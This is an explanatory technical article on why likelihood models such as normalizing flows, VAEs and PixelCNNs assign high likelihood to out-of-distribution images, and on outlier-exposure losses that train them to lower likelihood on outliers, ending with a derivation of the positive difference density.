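# Training likelihood models against outliers to detect out-of-distribution data

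## What is a likelihood model, and why does it fail to notice unfamiliar data?

Machine-learning systems regularly receive inputs unlike their training data, such as a hospital scan from an unfamiliar machine. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging those inputs. Data are in-distribution if they come from the source the model should represent, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A single out-of-distribution input is called an outlier. One long-standing proposal is to fit a probability model to the in-distribution data and distrust any input that has low probability under that model.

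A likelihood model assigns each input a probability or a density, either exactly or through a bound. Developers normally train it to give its training data high likelihood. Researchers have known since 2018 that image models of this kind can give unfamiliar data higher likelihood than familiar data, sometimes almost without exception. One response is to also train the model to give low likelihood to a set of outliers.

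### Three kinds of likelihood model

An autoregressive model breaks an input into a sequence and predicts each value from the ones before it. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each value, $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$. PixelCNN and its successor PixelCNN++ do this for the pixels of an image, and language models do it for text.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates data from a hidden variable $z$. Its likelihood is an integral over every possible $z$, which nobody can compute exactly for a realistic model, so training maximises a lower bound on $\log p(x)$ instead. The likelihood reported for a VAE in an OOD experiment is therefore an estimate or a bound.

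A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network $f$ that maps data to a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. Because the map is invertible, the density follows exactly from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The first term measures how probable the mapped point is under the Gaussian. The second corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around $x$. Flow designers choose layers that keep this determinant quick to compute. RealNVP and Glow, the two flows that appear most often in this literature, do this with coupling layers, which change one part of the input using only the other part.

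All three kinds are trained by maximum likelihood or an approximation to it, which adjusts the parameters to make the average $\log p(x)$ over the training data as high as possible. In expectation, this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true data distribution to the model, a measure of mismatch that averages the log-ratio of the true density to the model's density over the true data distribution.

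### From a likelihood to a detector

To turn such a model into a detector, the developer uses in-distribution validation data to pick a likelihood threshold, for instance one that rejects 5% of that data. The detector then flags every input whose likelihood falls below the threshold.

Held-out likelihood is the average log-likelihood a model assigns to in-distribution data it was not trained on. Researchers usually report it as bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of input values, so lower is better. For example, a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and a model that spread its probability evenly over all 256 levels of each value would score 8 bits per dimension.

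Detectors are also evaluated with AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random outlier gets a more outlying score than a random in-distribution input. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing papers but somewhat less relevant to deployment, where someone has to choose one. FPR95 is measured at a specific threshold, but papers define it differently. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines it as the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. Other papers swap the classes. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) defines it as the share of outliers wrongly accepted when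 the detector accepts 95% of the in-distribution inputs. The two quantities can differ considerably for the same detector, so comparing FPR95 figures across papers requires checking which definition each one uses.

### The ranking comes out upside down

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood it assigned to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from street photographs. The model had not trained on house numbers, so it should have given SVHN a lower likelihood, which means more bits per dimension. Instead, SVHN scored 2.389 bits per dimension, compared with 3.464 for unused CIFAR-10 images and 3.386 for the training images. Each image has 3,072 values, so SVHN scored about 3,300 fewer bits per image than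 the unused CIFAR-10 images.

The same thing happened with a Glow trained on FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), which gave higher likelihood to the handwritten digits of MNIST. Models trained on CelebA (celebrity faces) and on ImageNet photographs also gave higher likelihood to SVHN. A PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same effect, so it is not specific to flows. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the result, and early stopping would not have helped, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training.

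*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports AUROC scores that measure this failure in the two standard flows. These scores are the baselines for judging any attempted fix.

| Training data | Test outliers | RealNVP, AUROC % | Glow, AUROC % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3 | 6.4 |
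| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 99.99 | 99.96 |

An AUROC of 6.0% is far worse than guessing, which would score about 50%. It means that if we pick one SVHN image and one CIFAR-10 image at random, the SVHN image has the higher likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model about 94% of the time. The likelihood therefore separates the two datasets very well but ranks them in the wrong order.

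Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would not reliably fix this. It would turn 6.0% into 94.0%, but it would also turn the SVHN-trained RealNVP's 98.4% into 1.6%, and it wouldn't help with CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where the likelihoods of the two datasets mostly overlap. Even for a single model, outliers can have higher or lower likelihoods than normal data. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 got 15.8% AUROC against SVHN and 100% against Gaussian noise. Choosing which likelihoods to flag therefore requires knowing beforehand which sort of outlier is coming.

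The problem persists in newer flows. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, used a residual flow, a later design without coupling layers. Its AUROC was 2.6% when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, and 99.7% when the datasets were swapped.

### Maximum likelihood leaves the density open elsewhere

Raising a model's density on the training data does not guarantee that outliers will score low. People usually expect them to because a density must integrate to one, so raising it on the training data must lower it somewhere else. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that it need not fall where the outliers are, and their Proposition 1 makes this precise.

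Given a density $p$ that is bounded above, a finite training set, and any finite set of other points (the outliers), there is another density $p'$ that equals $p$ at every training point and is at least $c$ at every outlier, however large we choose $c$. The training objective depends only on the density at the training points, so $p$ and $p'$ get the same score.

The proof moves probability mass around:

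1. Draw a small ball around each training point. The mass inside the balls is at most $u$ times their total volume, so shrinking the balls makes it as small as one likes. Stop when it is no more than one half.
2. Leave $p$ untouched inside these balls. At least half of the total mass now lies outside them and is free to move.
3. Draw small balls around the outliers with a total volume of $1/(2c)$, and spread all of the free mass evenly over them. The density there is at least $\tfrac12 \div \tfrac{1}{2c} = c$.
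4. Set the density to zero everywhere else. The total is still one.

The two groups of balls must not overlap. This is possible whenever the outliers differ from the training points, because smaller radii (and, for the outliers, a larger $c$) separate the balls.

Good held-out likelihood does not rule out a reversed ranking. The model $p'$ would itself fail a held-out test, because it gives zero density to every new in-distribution image, but a finite held-out set can be added to the training set in step 1, and the proof still holds. A mixture of real models shows the same problem. Combine the CIFAR-10 Glow above, with 99% of the weight, and a Glow trained on SVHN, which Nalisnick and colleagues measured at 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN, with 1%. On a CIFAR-10 image, the mixture is worse than the original Glow by at most 0.015 bits in total, or about five millionths of a bit per dimension,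 which no benchmark would register. On SVHN it scores 2.059 bits per dimension or better, compared with 3.464 on CIFAR-10, so it still assigns higher likelihood to SVHN.

This shows that maximum likelihood permits the failure, but not that training leads to it, since the existence of a bad density is little evidence of which density a network will learn. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that this depends on inductive biases, the preferences built into an architecture and a training procedure. We can examine these biases in image models.

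### Low-level features dominate the likelihood

A coupling layer in a flow splits the pixels into two groups, in RealNVP often like the squares of a checkerboard. It leaves one group $x_{\text{id}}$ alone and updates the other:

$$y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big) \cdot \exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big)$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are outputs of a neural network. The determinant term in the likelihood grows with $s$, so training favours a large $s$. But a large $s$ would push the result into the tail of the Gaussian unless $t$ first cancels $x_{\text{change}}$ almost completely. The layer can do this when it predicts the hidden pixels accurately from the visible ones. So an image gets a high likelihood if its pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours, whatever it shows. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the coupling layers of a RealNVP trained only on clothing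 predicted the pixels of handwritten digits equally well. House numbers have large patches of a single colour, which makes their pixels easier to predict than those in photographs of dogs and trucks.

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained separate Glows on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes), SVHN, and 80 Million Tiny Images (a large set of small web images), and compared how the models rank images by likelihood. The rank correlation was above 0.96 for every pair of models, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so even a Glow trained on house numbers and one trained on animals and vehicles put images in nearly the same order.

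This also explains the asymmetry in the table. Both models assign higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. That ordering happens to be correct for the SVHN-trained flow, which scores 99%, but it is wrong for the CIFAR-10-trained flow, which scores 6%. The near-perfect scores are therefore poor evidence that a likelihood detector works.

Further experiments by Schirrmeister and colleagues narrow down what the ranking depends on. A crude score based only on the difference between each pixel and the mean of its neighbours correlated above 0.83 with the full Glow likelihood. Likelihoods from small Glows that had only processed patches of 8 by 8 pixels correlated above 0.95 with it. Another test combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the Fourier phases of another. People recognise the content of the image that supplied the phases, but the mixture's likelihood correlated below 0.05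 with that image's likelihood and above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes.

Experiments that alter the images lead to the same conclusion. Nalisnick and colleagues raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images simply by fading them towards grey. They describe SVHN as a dataset that "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean pixel values and a smaller variance. Kim and Yoon made the opposite kind of change, adding faint Gaussian noise to SVHN images before scoring them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. At a standard deviation of about 0.01, or two or three brightness levels out of 256, the digits were still recognizable and had lost only their smoothness, but the AUROC rose close to 100%.

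The architecture also matters. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the convolutional layers of a Glow, which process an image through small local windows, with fully connected ones. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC rose from 15% to 81%, even though the model fit the data less well, with bits per dimension worsening from 2.9 to 4.8. That was a single pair of greyscale datasets, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports something similar for RealNVPs of various sizes trained on CelebA. Those with better likelihood on faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10. Stronger likelihood models therefore can't be relied on to solve the problem.

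Some researchers doubt that low-level features fully explain the failure. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists two rival explanations that are still current, typicality and estimation error. Typicality concerns where samples fall in a high-dimensional distribution. The density of a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is highest at its centre, but nearly every sample lies about 55 standard deviations away. An outlier near the centre can therefore have a higher density than any real sample, and *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, explains the reversed ranking of flows along these lines. Constant images fit this explanation, since the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 gave them its highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

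A decomposition that Kim and Yoon take from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem shows how the accounts fit together. Write $P$ for the in-distribution data, $Q$ for the outliers, $P_\theta$ for the model and $H$ for entropy, which here stands for how varied and complex the data are. The average log-likelihood of in-distribution data minus that of outliers equals

$$KL(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) - KL(P \,\|\, P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

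When the outliers are simpler than the in-distribution data, as house numbers are simpler than photographs, the entropy terms can make the difference negative, but only if the model also assigns the outliers appreciable density. If it gave house numbers almost no density, the first term would be enormous and the ranking would be correct. Maximum likelihood training allows the model to leave density on the outliers, and a bias toward smooth local structure causes it to do so.

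### Supplying what the training data leave out

The training data don't show where else an input might have come from. Whether an image is an outlier depends on how probable it is under other possible sources as well as under the in-distribution one, and a density for the in-distribution data gives only the latter probability. Using that density alone amounts to guessing the former. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that the likelihood is the optimal detector if the outliers are uniformly distributed. In pixel space, uniformly distributed images look like television static, unlike outliers such as images of house numbers or faces.

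Training a likelihood model on features from an image classifier instead of raw pixels can partly fix the problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this with a RealNVP, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 6% to 73%. The classifier had been trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, so this detector also relied on information beyond the in-distribution data.

A more direct way is to give the model examples that should score low. A collection of such examples is called an outlier set. It should share nothing with the test outliers, the OOD data researchers use to evaluate the finished detector, because nobody knows in advance which outliers the detector will encounter in use. Hendrycks and colleagues called the general method outlier exposure. It adds a loss on an outlier set to the model's ordinary training loss, so that the model learns to detect outliers from sources absent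 from its training. Negative training is the form of outlier exposure in which the added loss directly lowers the model's likelihood on the outlier set.

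## How do training objectives push likelihood down on outliers?

In the general form of outlier exposure that Hendrycks and colleagues gave, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{in}}\big[L(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{in},\; x' \sim \text{out}}\big[L_{\text{OE}}(x', x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is an in-distribution input, $x'$ comes from the outlier set, and $\lambda$ weights the added loss $L_{\text{OE}}$. For a likelihood model, $L(x)$ is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(x)$. $L_{\text{OE}}$ can take different forms, and the choice largely determines how far training lowers the likelihood of outliers.

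Losses that act directly on the likelihood all lead to a similar parameter update. Up to the scaling of the first term, each step of gradient descent moves the parameters along

$$\nabla \log p(x) - w(x')\, \nabla \log p(x').$$

The first term raises the likelihood of the in-distribution input and the second lowers that of the outlier. The weight $w(x')$ measures how strongly the loss pushes down the outlier's likelihood, and the push stops when $w$ reaches zero. We can therefore compare losses by how $w$ changes as an outlier becomes less likely.

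Log-likelihoods below are in nats, which use the natural logarithm. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so one bit per dimension equals $3{,}072 \times \ln 2$, or about 2,129 nats.

### The plain difference

The simplest objective to maximise is the log-likelihood of in-distribution data minus a multiple of the log-likelihood of outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{in}}[\log p(x)] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{out}}[\log p(x')].$$

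The objective gives every outlier the same weight, $w = \lambda$, however unlikely that outlier already is. It has no maximum, because $\log p(x')$ can fall towards minus infinity. The first term is bounded above, since a model of discrete pixel values can't assign an image a probability above one.

This imbalance can damage the model's fit to the in-distribution data. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and an outlier's log-likelihood falls from −10,000 to −20,000 nats. The detector gains almost nothing, because at −10,000 nats the outlier already scores 4.7 bits per dimension, well above the 3.4 or so of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. But the objective rises by 10,000 nats. To get the same rise from a photograph, the model would have to lower the photograph's score by 4.7 bits per dimension, which is more than the whole score. Most of the available improvement in the objective therefore comes from outliers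 that the detector already catches.

In a flow, the push can also get stronger as the outlier's likelihood falls. The Gaussian part of the log-likelihood is $-\tfrac12 \lVert z \rVert^2$ plus a constant, where $z = f(x')$ is the network's output for the outlier $x'$. The gradient of this term with respect to $z$ is $-z$, so lowering the term pushes $z$ directly away from the origin, with a strength proportional to its distance from the origin.

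### A fixed threshold

Kirichenko and colleagues limited the push with a threshold $c$. Their objective, again one to maximise, is

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{in}}} \sum_{x} \log p(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{out}}} \sum_{x'} \log p(x') \cdot I\big[\log p(x') > c\big].$$

The indicator $I$ equals one for outliers above the threshold $c$ and zero for the rest, and $N_{\text{out}}$ counts only the outliers still above $c$. Each of these gets a weight of $1/N_{\text{out}}$, and the rest get none.

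Since $N_{\text{out}}$ shrinks as outliers cross the threshold, the same total weight is divided among fewer images. If 31 of the 32 outliers in a batch have crossed, the last one gets a weight of 1. When it crosses too, the term drops out of the loss.

The formula describes the training gradient better than the training goal, because its value jumps at $c$. An outlier just above $c$ adds nearly $|c|$ to the outlier sum, while one just below adds nothing, so pushing an outlier below the threshold lowers the objective. The jump doesn't affect gradient ascent, because the indicator is constant on either side of it. Replacing the product with $\max(\log p(x'), c)$ and averaging over all the outliers would remove the jump, and training would still stop pushing down each image's likelihood at the same point.

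For colour images the threshold was $c = -100{,}000$, which is very low. Kirichenko and colleagues describe their pixels as integers from 0 to 255 with uniform noise added, the usual scale for bits per dimension. If the log-likelihoods are in nats on that scale, $c$ corresponds to

$$\frac{100{,}000}{3{,}072 \times \ln 2} \approx 47 \text{ bits per dimension}.$$

If the flow instead uses pixels rescaled to between 0 and 1, densities are 256 times higher per value, and the same $c$ corresponds to about 55 bits per dimension. Either figure is far higher than detection needs, since even a uniform model scores 8 bits per dimension. For greyscale images, $c$ is set to $-30{,}000$, or about 55 bits per dimension for 784 values on the integer scale.

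If the determinant term stayed at its usual size for photographs, an outlier would have to land about 430 units from the centre of the Gaussian in the flow's latent space to reach $c$ on the integer scale. A typical in-distribution image lies about 55 units from the centre. The threshold does stop the outliers' log-likelihood from falling without limit, but it takes effect long after the two datasets have separated.

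### A margin between two images

Hendrycks and colleagues used a relative stopping point for PixelCNN++. They compared each outlier with an in-distribution image, using the loss

$$\max\{0,\; \text{num\_pixels} + \text{nll}(x) - \text{nll}(x')\},$$

where nll is the negative log-likelihood. The loss is zero once the outlier's nll exceeds the in-distribution image's by at least num_pixels, which serves as the margin. Until then, its gradient is the same as that of the plain difference with equal weights, so it raises the likelihood of one image and lowers that of the other.

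For example, a model might assign 3.0 bits per dimension to an in-distribution image and 2.1 to an outlier, which is the wrong order because fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. This example assumes that nll is in nats and that num_pixels is 1,024, so each pixel of a 32 by 32 image counts once.

1. The in-distribution image has an nll of $3.0 \times 2{,}129 \approx 6{,}388$.
2. The outlier has an nll of $2.1 \times 2{,}129 \approx 4{,}472$.
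3. The loss is $1{,}024 + 6{,}388 - 4{,}472 \approx 2{,}940$ nats.
4. If the in-distribution image stays where it is, the loss reaches zero when the outlier's nll is $6{,}388 + 1{,}024 = 7{,}412$, or about 3.48 bits per dimension.

The margin here is 0.48 bits per dimension. Counting each colour value separately would make num_pixels 3,072 and the margin 1.44 bits per dimension, so training would keep pushing until the outlier reached about 4.44 bits per dimension. Both stopping points are much closer to the in-distribution data than the fixed threshold of 47 bits per dimension is.

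The calculation covers a single pair, but training draws new pairs all the time. The outlier at 3.48 no longer contributes when paired with the image at 3.0. When paired with a more detailed photograph at 4.0, it contributes about 2,130 nats. Averaged over pairs, its weight is

$$w(x') = \lambda \cdot \Pr_{x \sim \text{in}}\big[\text{nll}(x) > \text{nll}(x') - \text{num\_pixels}\big],$$

the share of in-distribution images that the outlier doesn't yet trail by the full margin, times $\lambda$. The push therefore weakens gradually, and ends only when the outlier is less likely, by the margin, than even the least likely in-distribution image. A few very detailed or noisy training images can keep it going for a long time.

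Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022) applied the same loss to a RealNVP for a robot that patrols corridors in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*. An autoencoder first compressed each camera image to 128 numbers, and the flow modelled those. They set $\lambda = 1$ and the margin to 100, which is about 0.8 nats per value, compared with 0.33 in the illustration above. After training, the flow mapped test anomalies further from the centre of its Gaussian than a flow trained without the margin loss did, as the gradient of the Gaussian term should make it do.

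### A comparison with a general model

The margin loss compares different images, which may differ in likelihood simply because one is smoother. Schirrmeister and colleagues instead compared two models on the same image. They first trained a general model $p_g$ on 80 Million Tiny Images, then trained the in-distribution model $p_{\text{in}}$ with an added loss on images $x'$ from that general dataset:

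$$L_o = -\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_g(x') - \log p_{\text{in}}(x')}{T}\right).$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability, so the loss is that of an ordinary binary classifier that uses the ratio of the two likelihoods to predict whether an image came from the general dataset. The temperature $T$ divides the log-ratio before it enters the sigmoid.

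Differentiating with respect to $\log p_{\text{in}}(x')$ gives the weight

$$w(x') = \frac{\lambda}{T}\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{in}}(x') - \log p_g(x')}{T}\right).$$

Schirrmeister and colleagues chose $T = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 6{,}000$ after a brief manual search on CIFAR-10 for the values that gave the best detection on the training set while keeping training stable. The same values also worked for PixelCNN++. If all the terms are in nats per image, the weight falls off as follows.

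| $\log p_{\text{in}}(x')$ compared with $\log p_g(x')$ | Difference in bits per dimension | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 nats higher | 2.35 | 5.96 |
| Equal | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1,000 nats lower | 0.47 | 1.61 |
| 3,000 nats lower | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| 5,000 nats lower | 2.35 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 nats lower | 4.70 | 0.0003 |

The downward push on an outlier's likelihood never stops completely, but it soon becomes negligible, and the temperature $T$ determines how soon. With $T = 1$, the sigmoid would be almost zero once the model's log-likelihood for the outlier was 20 nats below the general model's. That gap is less than 0.01 bits per dimension, so the two models would barely separate.

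Because each image has its own reference point, this loss does not necessarily correct the ranking by raw likelihood. For example, the general model might score a nearly blank outlier at 0.6 bits per dimension. When the in-distribution model's score for that image reaches 2.95, the weight has fallen to 0.04, but the image is still more likely than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin loss would keep lowering its likelihood. A detector that uses the likelihood ratio would already have a clear signal, since the image's log-likelihood is 5,000 nats lower under the in-distribution model than under the general one.

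Schirrmeister and colleagues also added the loss to the general model's training, with in-distribution images as the outliers. In another variant, for labelled data, they replaced the flow's Gaussian with a mixture that had one component per class, and used images from the other classes as additional outliers for each component.

Even though the push fades, an outlier's likelihood can still become so small that the computer records its logarithm as minus infinity. In theory such an image contributes nothing to the loss, but in practice it breaks the arithmetic, so Schirrmeister and colleagues removed these images from each batch and skipped any batch that would lose more than 75% of its images. When they trained Glows with the margin loss for comparison, long runs were less stable than with the sigmoid loss.

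### Flat predictions for language models

For language models, Hendrycks and colleagues used a loss that does not depend on the words that actually occur in the outlier text. At each position of an outlier sequence, the model predicts a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a word or a character in their experiments). The added loss is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to that prediction. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a sequence of length $n$, its average per token is

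$$L_{\text{OE}}(x') = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{1}{V} \sum_{v=1}^{V} \log p(v \mid x'_1, \dots, x'_{t-1}).$$

A language model computes its probabilities from one raw score per token. At each position, the gradient of the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution with respect to the score of token $v$ is $p(v) - 1/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. Training therefore lowers the scores of tokens with probability above $1/V$ and raises the scores of those below it. The gradient is zero when every token has probability $1/V$, so the loss has a finite minimum. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, this minimum is $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits per word.

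This is negative training only in a loose sense. Outlier text usually becomes less likely, because a competent language model gives most words in ordinary prose a probability far above $1/V$. But if an outlier contains a word that the model had given a probability of one in a million, the loss makes that word more likely. Directly lowering the likelihood would instead push the probability of every observed word towards zero, with no endpoint.

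The added loss also can't flatten the model's predictions equally at every position. The model predicts the first token of a sequence before it has any evidence about where the text comes from, so that prediction is the same for in-distribution text and outliers, and the two losses conflict there. Later predictions can differ because the preceding words may indicate the source.

### A separate region for outliers in autoencoders

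A variational autoencoder has an encoder $q(z \mid x)$, a network that estimates which hidden variables $z$ could have produced an image. It also has a prior $p(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian. The lower bound on $\log p(x)$ that training maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - KL\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image, and the second penalises encodings far from the prior. Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga (2019), in *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders*, left this bound in place for in-distribution images and added a loss that gives outliers their own region of the latent space:

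$$L_{\text{OE}}(x') = KL\big(q(z \mid x') \,\|\, \bar p(z)\big).$$

The "negative prior" $\bar p$ is a standard Gaussian with its mean shifted by the same amount $a$ in every coordinate. In the experiments, $a$ was 25 with 100 latent coordinates for colour images, and 8 with 10 latent coordinates for greyscale images.

If the encoder places an outlier at $m$ along some coordinate, the gradient with respect to $m$ is $m - a$, so the pull towards the target $a$ grows with the outlier's distance from it and is zero once the outlier reaches it. The plain difference instead pushes a flow's outliers away from the centre without giving them a target.

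The shift also determines the penalty an outlier eventually receives. The KL divergence between the two priors is $\tfrac12 a^2 d$ for $d$ coordinates, or 31,250 nats for colour images and 320 for greyscale ones. The greyscale figure matches measurements by Csiszárik and colleagues, who trained on FashionMNIST with handwritten letters as the outlier set. The KL term averaged about 320 nats for unseen handwritten digits and about 16 for clothing. In that run they also trained the decoder, the network that turns $z$ back into an image, to reconstruct the letters, so the high penalty did not depend on poor reconstruction.

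They chose the shifts by testing a range of values on FashionMNIST against MNIST and on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The same pairs are also in their reported test results, so they tuned this hyperparameter with some access to the test outliers.

This loss directly lowers the bound. The true likelihood, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz$, depends only on the decoder and the prior, while the loss acts only on the encoder. It can affect the true likelihood only indirectly, because the encoder and decoder train together. VAE-based detectors normally score images with the bound, so the loss can still help them, but a more accurate estimate of the integral might rank the same images differently.

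Csiszárik and colleagues also tried replacing the outlier set with images generated by the VAE. The encoder then learns to map generated images to the negative prior, while an additional decoder loss, $KL(q(z \mid \hat x) \,\|\, p(z))$ for a generated image $\hat x$, trains the decoder to produce images that the encoder maps near the ordinary prior. The two networks are therefore trained adversarially, and the negatives change throughout training.

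### Energies instead of likelihoods

A closely related loss drops the requirement that probabilities total one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, computed an energy $E(x)$ from the outputs of an image classifier, with low energy meaning familiar. An energy corresponds to a density $e^{-E(x)}/Z$, but nobody computes the constant $Z$. They trained the classifier with two squared margins:

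$$\max\{0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}}\}^2 + \max\{0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x')\}^2.$$

The first term lowers the energy of in-distribution inputs until it is below $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second raises the energy of outliers until it is above $m_{\text{out}}$. Because the terms are squared, the gradient with respect to the energy shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. The developer fixes both margins in advance, as with the threshold $c$. Raising the energy of outliers does not require lowering it elsewhere, because $Z$ can change, whereas a normalised model that removes probability from outliers must add it to other inputs.

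### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

Developers can train a model with any of these losses from the start or use them to fine-tune a finished model. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned their likelihood models. They fine-tuned PixelCNN++ for two epochs (passes through the in-distribution data), which was enough for the training loss to converge, and the language models for five.

"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" compares fine-tuning a trained classifier on outliers with including outliers in training from the start. Without outlier exposure, a CIFAR-10 classifier wrongly flagged 34.9% of in-distribution images when it caught 95% of outliers. Fine-tuning reduced this to 9.5%, and training from scratch with outliers reduced it to 6.2%. Training from scratch also gave the lowest classification error, 4.3% against 5.3% after fine-tuning. The paper still uses fine-tuning in its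 other experiments because training from scratch takes more time and sometimes more memory.

Schirrmeister and colleagues started their in-distribution models from a copy of the general model. The log-ratio is therefore initially zero for every image, so the sigmoid loss begins at half its maximum weight. In a comparison without the outlier loss, a Glow fine-tuned this way on CIFAR-10 needed less than a fifth of the epochs to surpass the final result of one trained from scratch. The fine-tuned model finished at 3.36 bits per dimension, compared with 3.40 for the other.

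Neither comparison covers a likelihood model trained with an outlier loss, where the choice between fine-tuning and training from scratch might matter for another reason. Fine-tuning has to undo an upside-down ranking that maximum likelihood has already produced, while training from scratch can work against that ranking as it forms. Mantegazza and colleagues trained their flow from scratch, which took about 30 minutes, compared with 20 for the same flow without outliers. They kept the version with the best likelihood on normal validation images, so they used no outliers to decide when to stop.

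### The losses side by side

| Loss | Reference point | Stopping rule | Extra model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | None | Never stops | No |
| Thresholded difference (Kirichenko and colleagues) | A fixed log-likelihood $c$ | Stops for each outlier at or below $c$ | No |
| Margin loss (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The likelihood of a paired in-distribution input | Stops for each pair once the gap reaches the margin | No |
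| Sigmoid loss (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | The same input's likelihood under a general model | Fades over a range set by $T$, never exactly zero | Yes, a general model |
| Cross-entropy to uniform (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Equal probability for every token | Stops when predictions are uniform | No |
| Negative prior (Csiszárik and colleagues) | A shifted Gaussian in latent space | Stops when the encoder's output matches it | No |
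| Energy margin (Liu and colleagues) | Two fixed energies | Stops for outliers above $m_{\text{out}}$ and in-distribution inputs below $m_{\text{in}}$ | No |

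## What does a model trained this way end up estimating?

Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates the true density of the in-distribution data. Lowering the likelihood of outliers changes that target, because some in-distribution inputs resemble the outliers and lose density too. *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection* (Schmier, Koethe and Straehle, 2022) shows that the target under the plain difference loss is the positive difference density, which is the in-distribution density minus the outlier density, set to zero where negative and rescaled to integrate to one.

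Below, $p$ is the true density of the in-distribution data, $q$ is that of the outlier set, and $p_\theta$ is the model's density.

### Deriving the positive difference density

Schmier and colleagues gave the outlier term a weight of one. The same derivation works for any weight $\lambda$.

1. Write the two averages in the objective as integrals and combine them:
$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p_\theta] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p_\theta] = \int \big(p(x) - \lambda q(x)\big) \log p_\theta(x)\, dx.$$
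2. Split the input space into a region $A$ where $p > \lambda q$ and a region $B$ where $\lambda q > p$.
3. On $A$, the difference $p - \lambda q$ is positive. Dividing it by its total, $C = \int_A (p - \lambda q)\, dx$, gives a proper density $\bar p$, which is zero outside $A$. The part of the objective from $A$ equals $C\, \mathbb{E}_{\bar p}[\log p_\theta]$, which is ordinary maximum likelihood for data drawn from $\bar p$. It is highest when $p_\theta = \bar p$.
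4. The part from $B$ is $-\int_B (\lambda q - p) \log p_\theta\, dx$, which rises as the model's density falls. Removing all density from $B$ also frees it for use on $A$, so the two parts do not conflict.

The target is therefore

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{\max\{0,\; p(x) - \lambda q(x)\}}{C}.$$

Training needs only samples from $p$ and $q$, although nobody can sample from $\bar p$ or compute it directly.

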